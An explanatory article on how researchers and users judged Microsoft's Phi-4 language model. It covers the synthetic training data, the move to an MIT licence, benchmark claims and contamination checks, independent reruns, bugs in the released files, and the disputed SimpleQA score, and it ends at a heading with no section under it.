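# How researchers and users judged Microsoft's Phi-4

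## What did Microsoft claim for Phi-4, and what did people praise?

Phi-4 is a language model from Microsoft Research with 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Microsoft announced it on 12 December 2024 and put it on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, on 8 January 2025. It works only with text, mainly in English, and can take in about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. It was small for its time, and a compressed copy fits on a good laptop. Meta's Llama 3.3, which many people compared it with, has 70 billion parameters. Microsoft later used the name for related models such as Phi-4-reasoning, but "Phi-4" alone means the text model of December 2024.

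Developers usually improve a language model by making it larger and training it on more text. Since the Phi series began in 2023, its researchers have tried to get some of the same gain by choosing the training text more carefully and by having another language model write much of it like a textbook, with exercises and worked solutions. Text written by a language model is called synthetic data, and text written by people is called organic data.

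### The training data

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens. According to Microsoft's model card, training took 21 days on 1,920 Nvidia H100 processors. The training data was made up as follows.

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
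| Web rewrites | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Web | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Acquired sources (academic papers, books) | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Web rewrites, in which a model restates the content of a web page, are also synthetic, as is part of the code, so more than 55% of Phi-4's training tokens came from another model. Training went over the synthetic text almost fourteen times but the web text barely more than once (last column), because in smaller trials extra passes over synthetic text had raised MMLU scores more than fresh web pages did.

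The researchers built the synthetic text from "seeds", passages from web pages, books and code that they had filtered for reasoning and educational value. A model turned each seed into an exercise, a discussion or a chain of reasoning, then criticised its own draft and revised it. For code, they often took an existing snippet, had a model write an instruction for it, and kept the pair only if code regenerated from that instruction stayed close to the original. They also collected questions from websites and forums and had a model answer each one several times. They dropped a question as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or too vague if none did.

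Abdin and colleagues argue that model-written text is easier to learn from than human writing. A human solution to a mathematics problem may open with the final answer, because its author solved the problem before writing it up. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so it would have to produce that answer before doing any of the work. A model-written solution avoids this difficulty because a model produced each token from the ones before it. Human text was still important. The researchers found that questions from human sources taught the model substantially more than synthetic questions, and that small errors in a seed text could badly damage the documents a model derived from it.

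### From research licence to MIT licence

At first Microsoft offered Phi-4 only through Azure AI Foundry, its cloud service for AI developers. Neowin's *Microsoft introduces Phi-4, a 14B parameter state-of-the-art small language model* reported that the model was available under the Microsoft Research License Agreement, which allowed non-commercial use, and that Microsoft had promised to release it on Hugging Face the following week.

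Some users ran Phi-4 before Microsoft officially released the weights. By 15 December the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) had an unofficial copy from Hugging Face running on his own machine, as he reports in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, a post named after Microsoft's paper. The makers of Ollama, a program for running models locally, kept such copies out of their official library because the weights had leaked. Microsoft took the copying in good humour. Kowatek's *Microsoft makes Phi-4 model fully open source on Hugging Face* quotes the Microsoft engineer Shital Shah, who mentioned the "bootlegged" weights while announcing the official ones.

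Microsoft officially released Phi-4 on 8 January 2025, about three weeks later than promised and on better terms than some had expected. The Decoder's *Microsoft releases full Phi-4 model with weights under MIT license* (2024) had predicted a research licence in its original December text, but Microsoft chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. Microsoft had made a similar change with Phi-2, which also started under a research licence and moved to MIT in January 2024.

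Phi-4 has open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained numbers and run or change them. Anastassia Kornilova, in *What does Phi-4 tell us about Open Source licenses?*, points out that developers may use Phi-4's output to train other models, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict. They may also publish altered versions under any name, whereas derivatives of Llama 3 had to carry the Llama name. She adds that Phi-4 is not necessarily "Open Source AI" in the full sense. Microsoft has not released the training data, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Phi* entry finds only very generic statements about its contents.

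### The scores

Microsoft based most of its case for Phi-4 on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU covers many academic subjects, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions. Microsoft ran the tests itself, using a public testing framework from OpenAI.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU | GPQA | MATH |
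|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 84.8 | 56.1 | 80.4 |
| Phi-3 | 14 billion | 77.9 | 31.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 79.9 | 42.9 | 75.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 85.3 | 49.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 86.3 | 49.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | not public | 88.1 | 50.6 | 74.6 |

Microsoft's boldest claim is that Phi-4 surpassed its "teacher", GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on some tests. Microsoft used GPT-4o to help produce the training text and to judge Phi-4's answers in the later stages of training. Phi-4 outscored it by 5.5 points on GPQA and 5.8 on MATH. Because a student model would not normally outscore its teacher, Abdin and colleagues take this as evidence that their methods go beyond distillation, the copying of a stronger model's abilities into a weaker one. GPT-4o is ahead on the other eleven tests in their full table, though on one of them by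 only 0.2 points.

Phi-4 gained much of its GPQA lead during post-training, the stage that teaches a pretrained model to answer questions rather than just continue text. The first step, training on example answers, left it at 47.3, below GPT-4o. Two rounds of preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse response and pushes it towards the better one, raised the score to 56.1. The first round used a new technique called pivotal token search. The researchers restarted the model from many points along an answer and measured how often it went on to reach the correct result. Sometimes a single token sharply raised or lowered those odds. They then trained the model on these tokens alone, so that it learned from the choices that had decided the outcome. On MATH, the model already scored 77.1 before preference training, so the training text explains more of its performance there.

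Phi-4 beat Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size (14 billion parameters) from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 9 of 12 public benchmarks, though two of the wins were by a single point. Its results against larger models were more mixed. Sébastien Bubeck, a leader of the Phi work who had recently moved to OpenAI, put Phi-4 in the same category as Llama 3.3, "win some, lose some", with a fifth of the parameters. That is a fair reading of the table, where Phi-4 beats Llama on six of thirteen benchmarks. But some of its margin over Llama comes from the testing framework, whose strict formatting rules lower Llama models' scores, as Abdin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Meta reports a score of 77 for Llama 3.3 on the MATH benchmark, which would cut Phi-4's lead there from 14 points to about 3.

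Microsoft's researchers also acknowledged that Phi-4 did worst on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (3.0), DROP, a reading-comprehension test (75.5, ten points behind the smaller Qwen), and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions (63.0). They disputed that the first two scores reflected the model's real ability but accepted the third as a true weakness. They listed other faults, including inventing biographies for plausible names, giving long-winded answers to simple questions, and occasionally treating 9.9 as smaller than 9.11.

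### The early praise

Commenting on the paper within days of its publication, Willison called the use of synthetic data the most interesting thing about the model. He quoted at length from the passages on how the researchers produced this data, including their statement that it is no "cheap substitute" for organic data.

Training on synthetic text raises concerns about model collapse. When models learn repeatedly from the output of earlier models, mistakes can pile up and rare material can drop out until quality falls. Abdin and colleagues trained a model of 13 billion parameters on synthetic text alone, with more than 20 passes over each source. Its scores kept rising, and on most benchmarks it ended ahead of the Phi-3 model of similar size. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it fell 14.8 points behind, though the gap shrank to 7.7 points when web rewrites made up half of the mixture.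 Reasoning did not collapse but knowledge suffered, so the researchers kept ordinary web pages in Phi-4's training data. The experiment covered only one generation of model-written text, seeded with human writing, and cannot show what would happen over many generations.

Willison also praised Phi-4 at its official release, describing it in *microsoft/phi-4* (2025) as apparently another "GPT-4 class model that can run on a good laptop". He based the GPT-4 comparison on Microsoft's benchmark scores, but had checked the laptop claim himself, using a compressed version that took 7.7 gigabytes. In the one trial he published that day, he asked for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle and captioned the result "hardly recognizable". Four days later he repeated the GPT-4 comparison on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in *Phi 4 available on Ollama*, a thread started by the user eadz (2025). There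 he listed Phi-4 with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 as models that had made running AI at home worthwhile again, and said that the best hosted models, including GPT-4o, were still better. The comparison is an experienced user's opinion, and "GPT-4 class" is more modest praise than it sounds, because the original GPT-4 was by then almost two years old.

In *Phi-4 Beats Models Five Times Its Size*, The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credited most of the model's advantage to how the researchers built their datasets. It concluded that better data could still improve small models. The article again relied on Microsoft's own table for evidence.

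Other people in the Hacker News thread had run tests of their own:

- The user lhl tried Phi-4 on a set of Japanese tasks and found it much better than earlier Phi models and comparable to much larger ones. This is a notable result for a model that Microsoft did not intend for multilingual use. The same user flagged the low IFEval score as something to watch.
- The user sgk284 had a business task on which small models try to match GPT-4o's decisions. With no examples to follow, Phi-4 agreed with GPT-4o 37% of the time. With well-chosen examples in the prompt it agreed 97% of the time, level with the smaller OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini. The figure measures agreement with another model and not correctness.
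- The user mythz, who helps to run a question-and-answer site for programmers, put the 1,000 most popular questions from Stack Overflow to a range of models. Phi-4 came third, ahead of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the site adopted it as a default model.

The mythz result is the most striking of these and also the least reliable. Another language model, Mixtral, graded the answers, and second place went to a model built on a larger version of Mixtral. One reply dismissed the ranking for that reason alone. Another pointed out that models had probably seen the most popular Stack Overflow questions in training. Still, mythz had been sceptical before the test and was willing to use the model after it.

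### The reputation of earlier Phi models

That scepticism was common. In the same post, mythz wrote that every previous Phi model had been disappointing because it performed so much worse in practice than on benchmarks. The Decoder closed its December article with the same warning. The Batch reported that some researchers had found signs that earlier versions were overfitted to certain benchmarks, meaning that training had raised their test scores more than their ability at anything else.

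Unlike those who felt let down, Willison had good first impressions of the smallest Phi-3 model. When Phi-3 appeared in April 2024, he wrote that "the vibes are good", and in May he thought it the best model of its size. But his posts tagged "phi" also record a poor first test of the version that reads images.

Microsoft's table for Phi-4 partly supports the complaint. On MMLU, an exam that draws many of its questions from the web, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 trails the Qwen 2.5 model of the same size by only 2 points. On ArenaHard, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests, it trails by more than 24 points. Some gap is expected because Qwen 2.5 was newer, but a user who had picked Phi-3 for its MMLU score would have had reason to feel misled.

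On the third page of their paper, Abdin and colleagues said they had improved the removal of test questions from the training data since the earlier Phi models. They also reported a high score on mathematics contests from November 2024, which took place after they had finished collecting that data. The Batch mentioned the improved removal process and the appendix that describes it, and said it trusted that independent tests would confirm the scores.

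## Did outside tests bear out the benchmark scores?

Outside testers who ran the same science and mathematics benchmarks got results within about two points of Microsoft's. These reruns confirmed the scores, but they couldn't address sceptics' worry that Phi-4's training had prepared it for tests in particular, which would make a high score weaker evidence of its ability than the same score from another model.

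### The sceptics' argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Another language model wrote more than half of Phi-4's training text, following instructions from Microsoft's researchers.
2. The researchers could therefore choose the subjects and the format of that text, and they knew which benchmarks people would use to judge the model.
3. Even if the text contains no actual test questions, it can resemble the tests, with many multiple-choice science questions and short mathematics problems that have a single answer.
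4. A model trained on such text gains more on the tests than it does in ordinary use.

The engineer Sean Goedecke later made a similar case in an essay. The complaints on Hacker News were based on experience with earlier Phi models. They are a good reason to test Phi-4, but they do not measure how misleading its scores are.

Microsoft's own paper offers some support for the third step. The first round of preference training used about 250,000 examples, including roughly 133,000 multiple-choice questions and 77,000 mathematics examples. Abdin and colleagues reported that during that round the GPQA score rose from 47.3 to 53.6 and the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 61.9 to 70.0. The IFEval score fell from 66.2 to 63.0.

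The second round of training, with GPT-4o as the judge, raised the ArenaHard score from 66.5 to 75.4. ArenaHard also uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, and the researchers note that this kind of training was particularly useful on that benchmark. Training a model to suit a judge can improve its score more than its usefulness to people.

Microsoft trained Phi-4 heavily on the formats in which it later did best. This isn't cheating, and training on science questions may well teach a model to reason about science.

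### Removing test questions from the training data

Microsoft first responded to the suspicion by saying it had cleaned the data. Its researchers compared their training text with 20 benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA and MATH. Their program looked for any 13 consecutive words that also appeared in a test, ignoring common phrases such as standard lists of answer options. It then looked for runs of seven words and flagged any passage that shared too many of them with a test.

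The program catches copies with small changes. In one example from the paper, a test question gives the number of oarsmen in a boat and asks for the weight of a new man, while the training version gives the man's weight and asks for the number. The program caught the copy because the two versions shared a long run of words.

The method does not reliably catch a reworded question. Abdin and colleagues concede that this leaves "some uncertainty about the true extent of generalization". The problem matters more for Phi-4 than for most models because its training data included rewritten web pages. If a page contained a test question and a model restated it, the new version might share no long run of words with the original. The paper gives no way to tell how often, if ever, this happened.

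The list of 20 benchmarks protected against leaked questions leaves out SimpleQA, DROP and IFEval, Phi-4's three weakest tests. This counts against the idea that leaks explain the high scores, since they should have inflated scores on the unprotected tests too. The omissions fit the broader suspicion better, because the list may simply show which tests the team had in mind while building the model.

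### The November 2024 mathematics contests

Microsoft's second and stronger reply was to test Phi-4 on the November 2024 AMC 10 and AMC 12, math contests for American school students. The questions became available on or after 6 November, after the team had collected its training data and the other models in the comparison had come out, so none of the models could have seen the questions.

There were four papers of 25 questions each, but some questions appeared on more than one paper, so only 78 were different. A correct answer earned 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, for a maximum of 150. Phi-4 averaged 91.8, according to Maginative's *Phi-4*, and Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 came next with 89.8. The Decoder printed these figures as percentages, but they are points out of 150. A student who left nothing blank would need about 15 correct answers out of 25 to match Phi-4. Phi-4's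 2-point lead over Gemini is a third of the points for one correct answer, so the two are best treated as level.

Abdin and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they scored three final candidate models on the contests. When they made their choice, they had seen the scores of the other two but not of the one they picked. All three averaged above 89, so the choice could have made little difference to the result.

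The MATH benchmark draws on older contests of the same kind, so this test was close to a rerun of MATH with new questions. The result is good evidence that Phi-4's mathematics score does not depend on memorised answers, but much weaker evidence against the sceptics' full argument. If Microsoft had filled the training data with contest-style exercises, they would help on new contests as well as old ones. A mathematics contest also doesn't measure how the model handles law, history or badly worded emails.

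### Independent scores

The *Phi-4* entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of models lists a score of 56% on GPQA Diamond, and Microsoft had reported 56.1% on the same subset of GPQA. The model scored 65% on MATH Level 5, the hardest of that benchmark's five levels. This is lower than Microsoft's 80.4%, which is to be expected because Microsoft's figure covered all levels.

Artificial Analysis, which publishes *Phi-4 Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, also tested the model. Design for Online's profile of Phi-4, *Microsoft*, uses data from Artificial Analysis and Hugging Face. It gives scores of 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, 81% on MATH-500 (a sample of 500 MATH problems) and 71.4% on MMLU-Pro, all slightly above Microsoft's figures for the corresponding tests.

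The profile also lists a score of 18% on the 2025 AIME, a harder contest for students who do well in the AMC. It took place in February 2025, after Microsoft had released the weights, so the questions cannot have been in the training data. Phi-4 scored 14.3% on an older AIME set. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the difference means little, but a model that had memorised the older questions should have done worse on the new ones.

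These results also support one of Microsoft's larger claims. Epoch AI described Phi-4 as the best-performing downloadable model of its time on GPQA Diamond, ahead of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. OpenAI's o1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, still scored 20 points higher than Phi-4 on GPQA Diamond and 29 points higher on MATH Level 5.

Published scores often hold up on a rerun, however. When Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models with its own runs, none differed significantly. No Microsoft model was among the eight, but Phi-4 fits the pattern. The match is a reason to believe that Microsoft reported its results fairly. It does not answer the sceptics, because a model trained too closely to a test will score just as well when someone else runs it.

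A better check is to compare Phi-4 with another model across different kinds of task. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index that puts Phi-4 level with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, though the two models are less evenly matched on individual benchmarks.

| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o (November 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 65% | 50% |
| GPQA Diamond | 56% | 48% |
| LiveBench (mixed subjects, regularly updated questions) | 42% | 52% |
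| Lech Mazur Writing (creative writing) | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Overall index | 129 | 129 |

LiveBench is the most useful of these for the dispute, because its makers keep adding new questions so that models cannot learn them in advance. Phi-4 is ten points behind GPT-4o there, the same gap Microsoft found in its own run, where Phi-4 scored 47.6 and GPT-4o scored 57.6. Llama 3.3 also scored 57.6, and the Qwen model of Phi-4's size scored 46.6.

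Microsoft's private benchmark, PhiBench, gives a similar ranking. Microsoft's researchers wrote its questions from scratch and included tasks such as debugging code and finding errors in proofs. Phi-4 scored 56.2, ahead of the same-sized Qwen at 49.8 but slightly behind GPT-4o-mini at 58.7 and far behind GPT-4o at 72.4. The researchers had used PhiBench to choose Phi-4's data and training settings, so any bias in the test should favour Phi-4.

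On fresh and varied questions, Phi-4 looks strong for its size but loses its advantage over GPT-4o. This doesn't necessarily mean overfitting, because Microsoft trained the model with mathematics and science in mind, and it may really be better at those subjects than at others. But its GPQA and MATH scores were too high to be a good guide to its general ability.

Phi-4 scores 10 on Artificial Analysis' own index, just below the average of 11 for comparable open models. This is weak evidence about the claims of December 2024, because the index compares Phi-4 with newer models and many of its ten tests involve working as an agent, for example by carrying out tasks in a computer terminal. Artificial Analysis' *Phi-4* gives the same model a score of 6, equal to the median, on a later version of the index with different tests.

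### Why the Open LLM Leaderboard gave much lower scores

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ran many open models through the same tests, and its results for Phi-4 looked very poor. Phi-4 scored 20.8 on GPQA and about 6 on IFEval, while Microsoft had reported 56.1 and 63.0.

Much of the GPQA gap is a matter of arithmetic. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random gets 25% right. The leaderboard rescaled its results so that guessing counted as zero and a perfect score as 100. Phi-4 had answered 40.6% of the questions correctly:

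(40.6 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 0.208, or 20.8 on the leaderboard's scale.

Microsoft's 56.1 would become 41.5 on that scale. The fair comparison on Microsoft's own scale is between 40.6 and 56.1, a gap of about 15 points instead of 35.

The rest probably comes from the leaderboard's test method. It checked which of the four options the model rated most likely, without letting it work through the problem first. Epoch AI's standard prompt includes an instruction to think step by step. That makes a big difference to a model like Phi-4, which was trained on a great many worked solutions.

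Rescaling cannot explain the IFEval result, because IFEval has no answer options to guess among. It tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. A score of 6 would mean that Phi-4 failed to follow nearly all of them. This is hard to believe, because Epoch AI's GPQA prompt requires a final line in a fixed format, and Phi-4 could not have scored 56% there if it failed to follow such instructions.

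The more likely cause is the chat template, the set of markers that wraps each turn of a conversation. Phi-4 was trained to answer prompts with those markers in the right places. If they are missing or wrong, it may continue the prompt instead of following it. IFEval applies its rules strictly, so a reply fails if it reaches the word limit and keeps going, or if a stray marker follows the required closing words.

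Strict matching can miss correct answers in mathematics too. In the AMC test, every model often left its final answer out of the box that the prompt required. Microsoft used GPT-4o to find the answer in each solution and gave credit if it was correct. A program that only looked for the box would have marked many of the same solutions wrong.

Still, Phi-4 really was poor at following instructions. Even Microsoft's own figure was well below the 78.7 scored by the same-sized Qwen. Abdin and colleagues say the model has trouble with strict table formats, set bullet structures and exact stylistic limits. They blame training data that concentrated on questions and reasoning, and say they are confident that synthetic data aimed at the problem would improve the results significantly. They may be right, but their explanation is close to the sceptics' view that the model is good at what its makers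 wrote exercises for.

### Faults in the released files

Some of the trouble with markers came from Microsoft. On 10 January 2025, two days after the official release, the makers of Unsloth, a program for fine-tuning models, announced that they had found and fixed several bugs. The trained weights were fine. The faults were in the accompanying files, which tell other software how to feed text to the model and when to stop it. Daniel and Michael (2025), in *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes*, describe three kinds of problem:

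- **The end marker.** The files named the marker for the end of a text as the signal to stop, when it should have been the marker for the end of a turn. Software therefore kept going past the end of the answer, and both markers could turn up in the output.
- **The padding marker.** When people fine-tune a model, they fill short examples with padding so that all have the same length, and the training ignores the padding. Phi-4's files used one marker for both padding and stopping. Training then ignored the stop signal as well, and the fine-tuned model might never learn to finish.
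- **The chat template.** It always opened a new turn for the assistant, whether or not the software had asked for one. Most programs that serve models do not expect this.

The evidence that the fixes helped is encouraging but thin. Daniel and Michael cite one user's private multiple-choice test, another user's request for a house drawn in text characters, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, where they say their version did better than Microsoft's or about the same. They also report that a compressed copy of their version scored well above Microsoft's uncompressed one, especially on MMLU. Compression usually reduces a model's accuracy, so this result suggests that the original files made the model perform worse than it could. But Daniel and Michael were promoting their own software, and the leaderboard results were mixed.

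Microsoft adopted fixes, though one complaint was that this took almost a month. During that time, someone who downloaded the official version and found that it rambled or didn't stop could easily have blamed the model, so its settings may have caused some of the early disappointment with Phi-4. This doesn't apply to Microsoft's published scores, which it had produced in December with its own software.

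One of the fixes seems to have caused a new fault. In 2026, someone proposing a further change to the files reported that Phi-4 could now keep writing after finishing its answer. Where it should have stopped, the model gave a probability of 0.72 to a stop marker that the revised files no longer recognised, so the software did not end the answer. Programs that accept either stop marker would avoid the problem.

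## What does the SimpleQA score of 3.0 show?

Phi-4's lowest published score was on SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short, mostly obscure factual questions. It scored below every other model in the table by Abdin and colleagues, including its predecessor.

| Model | Parameters | SimpleQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 5.4 |
| Phi-3 | 14 billion | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not public | 9.9 |
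| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o | not public | 39.4 |

Phi-4's SimpleQA score of 3.0 is less than half of Phi-3's, but Microsoft's researchers deny that it knows that much less. They had taught Phi-4 to admit when it didn't know an answer, and they argue that the scoring rule penalised it for doing so. They even consider its behaviour on the test better than Qwen's.

### How the scoring works

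A grader marks each SimpleQA answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that gives as many correct answers as possible and as few incorrect ones. To combine the two aims in one number, Microsoft says it used the F-score. This is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model got right (c) and the share it got right among those it attempted (c/a, where a is the share attempted). The harmonic mean of two numbers is twice their product divided by their sum, so the formula reduces to:

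F = 2c ÷ (1 + a)

If a model attempts every question, a is 1 and the F-score is the percentage correct. If it declines some questions and gets the same number right, its score rises, but always to less than double that percentage.

Abdin and colleagues give an example of how the F-score can fall when a model becomes more cautious. A model that always guesses gets 6% of the questions right and 94% wrong, for an F-score of 6%. After training in caution, it gets 3% right and 3% wrong and declines the other 94%. Its score drops to 2 × 3% ÷ 1.06, or about 5.7%, even though it makes far fewer errors.

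The researchers are right about the formula, but it doesn't explain a score as low as 3.0. An F-score of 3.0 means that Phi-4 answered at most 3% of the questions correctly. The share would be 3% if it declined none of them and about 1.5% if it declined nearly all. The cautious model in the example would have scored almost twice as high as Phi-4.

### What Phi-4 answered

A chart by Abdin and colleagues breaks down the finished model's answers, and OSS Report's profile of Phi-4 also gives the chart's figures for the base model, the version before post-training. The last three rows below are calculated from those figures.

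| | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Not attempted | 3.2% | 81.1% |
| Incorrect | 90.0% | 15.8% |
| Correct | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| Correct among attempted | 7.0% | 16.4% |
| F-score | 6.9 | 5.2 |

Post-training removed more than four-fifths of the wrong answers and more than half of the right ones.

The finished model's F-score works out to 5.2, not the published 3.0. The published figure almost exactly matches the plain share of correct answers, so Microsoft's table probably mislabels that share as an F-score, unless the chart and the table come from different runs. The two measures are nearly equal for a model that answers every question, so the difference matters most for one that declines often. A score of 5.2 would put Phi-4 about level with Qwen's 5.4, although Qwen's score might rise too if it also declined many questions.

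Phi-4's model card, the page on Hugging Face that describes the model, once gave a third SimpleQA score, 7.1. In *Update README.md*, gugarosa and Kauffmann replaced the table containing that score with the one that has 3.0. The old table probably came from an earlier round of testing, since it also had different scores for other models, with GPT-4o-mini at 9.3 instead of 9.9, and gave Phi-4 83.3 on the reading test DROP instead of 75.5. The change doesn't look like an attempt to hide a bad result, because the new SimpleQA score was worse. A score of 7.1 is close to the base model's result, so Microsoft may have tested a version that had not yet learned to decline to answer.

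The same edit removed the old card's explanation that Phi-4 "simply does not have the capacity to store too much world knowledge", which gave SimpleQA as the example and suggested adding a search engine. The paper makes a similar point about the model's size in its list of weaknesses, but defends the SimpleQA result as a choice about behaviour. Both explanations can be true, since the base model attempted nearly every question and was still wrong nine times out of ten.

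### How Microsoft trained the model to decline

Without special training, Phi-4 almost never answered "I don't know." When asked to name the 297th-ranked tennis player, it would make up a plausible answer. The researchers used pretraining to give the model as much information as they could, then post-training to teach it the limits of its knowledge.

Microsoft's researchers began with trivia questions from sources such as TriviaQA. They ran Phi-4 several times on each question to estimate how often it would answer correctly. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, a polite refusal, and a "bogus" version of the question that nobody could answer, along with a refusal for that version. For instance, it might replace Amelia Earhart with an invented Edgar Greenwood and ask when he crossed the Atlantic.

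The researchers used this material in two ways:

- **Example answers.** Where Phi-4 was usually right, the example showed the correct answer. Where it was usually wrong, the example showed a refusal, as it did for every bogus question.
- **Preference pairs.** If Phi-4 sometimes got a question right, it learned to prefer the correct answer to a refusal. If it sometimes got the question wrong, it learned to prefer a refusal to the wrong answer. These pairs used only the first five tokens of each response.

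When Phi-4 answered a question inconsistently, both kinds of pair applied, so the training ranked a correct answer first, a refusal second and a wrong answer last. These pairs and the safety examples together made up 3,000 of about 250,000 preference-training examples in the first round and roughly 44,000 of 850,000 in the second.

The finished model had learned something about which questions it could answer. If it had declined questions at random, it would have kept the base model's 7% success rate on the ones it still attempted, and would have answered about 1.3% of all questions correctly. It actually answered 3.1% correctly.

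### The dispute on Hugging Face

The harshest criticism came from the user phil111 in *I Don't Understand This Model*, a Hugging Face discussion. Between Phi-3 and Phi-4, the MMLU score had risen from 78 to 85 while the SimpleQA score had fallen from 7.6 to 3. The user thought Microsoft had filtered most popular knowledge out of the training data to make room for the subjects MMLU covers, leaving a model that could answer questions about virology but not about films, music, sport or television.

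phil111 had also spent more than a year running a private test on over 100 models. The models had to recall, without multiple-choice options, facts that phil111 considered among the best known in each field, such as the six main characters of a television show and the actors who played them. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored about 88.5 out of 100, and Llama 3 with 8 billion scored 69.7. Phi-4 scored "well below" the 8-billion model and even below Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. According to phil111, Phi-4 freely made up answers and never declined to answer.

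This is one user's unpublished test, and phil111 gave no exact score for Phi-4. When another participant asked for examples of the model's nonsensical stories, phil111 described a few typical errors, such as turning a famous man into a woman because he had a unisex first name like Kelly, but posted no output. Others in the thread disagreed about the model's general quality. One found it excellent after using it for days on many tasks, while another complained that it refused simple requests and kept repeating itself.

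In a separate thread, *SimpleQA score*, frappuccino asked whether the 3.0 was real. The reply credited Microsoft with "integrity" for publishing the number and reported that Phi-4 had done much worse than two smaller models on a personal test of knowledge. It repeated phil111's arguments, including the complaint about virology, so it may well describe the same test.

The user noneUsername answered phil111 by criticising SimpleQA itself. Microsoft's paper quotes a question about the margin of victory in the 1906 Bodmin by-election. noneUsername thought it a waste for a model of any size to memorise such things, and would have applauded a low score. In noneUsername's view, the aim was to copy human thinking, "not to get a talking Wikipedia", and a model could look up such a fact when necessary. noneUsername also argued that phil111's results did not contradict Microsoft's chart unless they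 came from SimpleQA. phil111 replied that the private test was different and used much better-known facts.

The two users agreed more than their tone suggested. phil111 accepted that the Bodmin question was too obscure for a small model. noneUsername accepted that open models were increasingly overfitted to MMLU, and wanted the Phi-4 team to pay more attention to popular culture. A third user, anttip, objected to keeping only important facts. anttip argued that most facts appear rarely in text, so a model that learns only the common ones gets a distorted picture of the world.

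### Did Phi-4 lose knowledge?

Microsoft's training experiments support a milder version of phil111's complaint. The synthetic-only test model lost 14.8 points on TriviaQA, which shows that this kind of training can greatly reduce general knowledge. But Phi-4 was also trained on human text, and its TriviaQA score was only 0.7 points below Phi-3's after pretraining, or 1.5 points below after the extra training that let it read longer texts. Its MMLU score was about 3 points higher than Phi-3's. TriviaQA is much closer than SimpleQA to the popular knowledge phil111 had in mind, so a collapse in that knowledge from Phi-3 to Phi-4 should have shown up there.

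However, the researchers traded some knowledge for other skills. In smaller trials, they varied the mix of synthetic text, web pages and web rewrites in three-quarters of the training data. The table shows, in points, how each alternative compared with the mixture they chose.

| Alternative mixture | TriviaQA | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text only | −3.0 | +0.8 |
| Synthetic text and web rewrites | −3.7 | +0.4 |
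| Synthetic text and web pages | +6.9 | 0.0 |
| Equal parts of all three | +3.3 | −2.2 |

They accepted a slightly lower average than the first two mixtures would have given, and said they did so to improve knowledge. But they also rejected the third, which would have added 6.9 points on TriviaQA without changing the average. Its main drawback was in programming, where it scored 4.3 points lower on one test and 2.0 lower on another.

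Microsoft tried to keep some popular knowledge in Phi-4's training data, so it is also too strong to say that the company filtered it out. Abdin and colleagues kept only a small fraction of the web. They admit that their filters favoured pages with scientific and technical words, so they built a separate process to bring in more good pages on the arts, history, travel, culture and entertainment. They don't report how much this added. A filter that selects for educational value and reasoning would still leave out a lot of what people write about television.

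Most of the drop in the SimpleQA score from Phi-3 to Phi-4 came during post-training. Phi-4's base model got 6.8% of the questions right, less than a point below Phi-3's score of 7.6. The score then fell almost 4 points to 3.0. The comparison is rough because Phi-3's score is for the finished model, and its base model may have scored higher.

phil111 knew about the base model's result and had another explanation for the drop. Heavy fine-tuning, phil111 argued, scrambles facts that a model holds only weakly. In one of phil111's tests, a base model correctly named a film character as Dede, while a version fine-tuned for programming called her DoDo. The scores at each stage can't settle the matter. SimpleQA had already fallen to 3.7 after the first step of post-training, but that step mixed refusals with billions of tokens of other examples.

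Abstention alone could explain the drop in correct answers. The finished model declined 81% of the questions, and its share of correct answers was 3.7 percentage points lower than the base model's. The base model would have needed to get only one in 22 of the declined questions right to account for that difference, and its usual success rate was higher, about one in 14. Fine-tuning may still have done some damage. To measure it, Microsoft would have had to make the finished model answer every question, and the paper reports no such test.

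So the fall from Phi-3 to Phi-4 is mostly a change in behaviour. But Phi-4 still seems to have limited factual knowledge, since even the base model scored only 6.8%, below GPT-4o-mini's 9.9% and the roughly 8% that phil111 gave for typical models of around 8 billion parameters.

### Would a search engine fix it?

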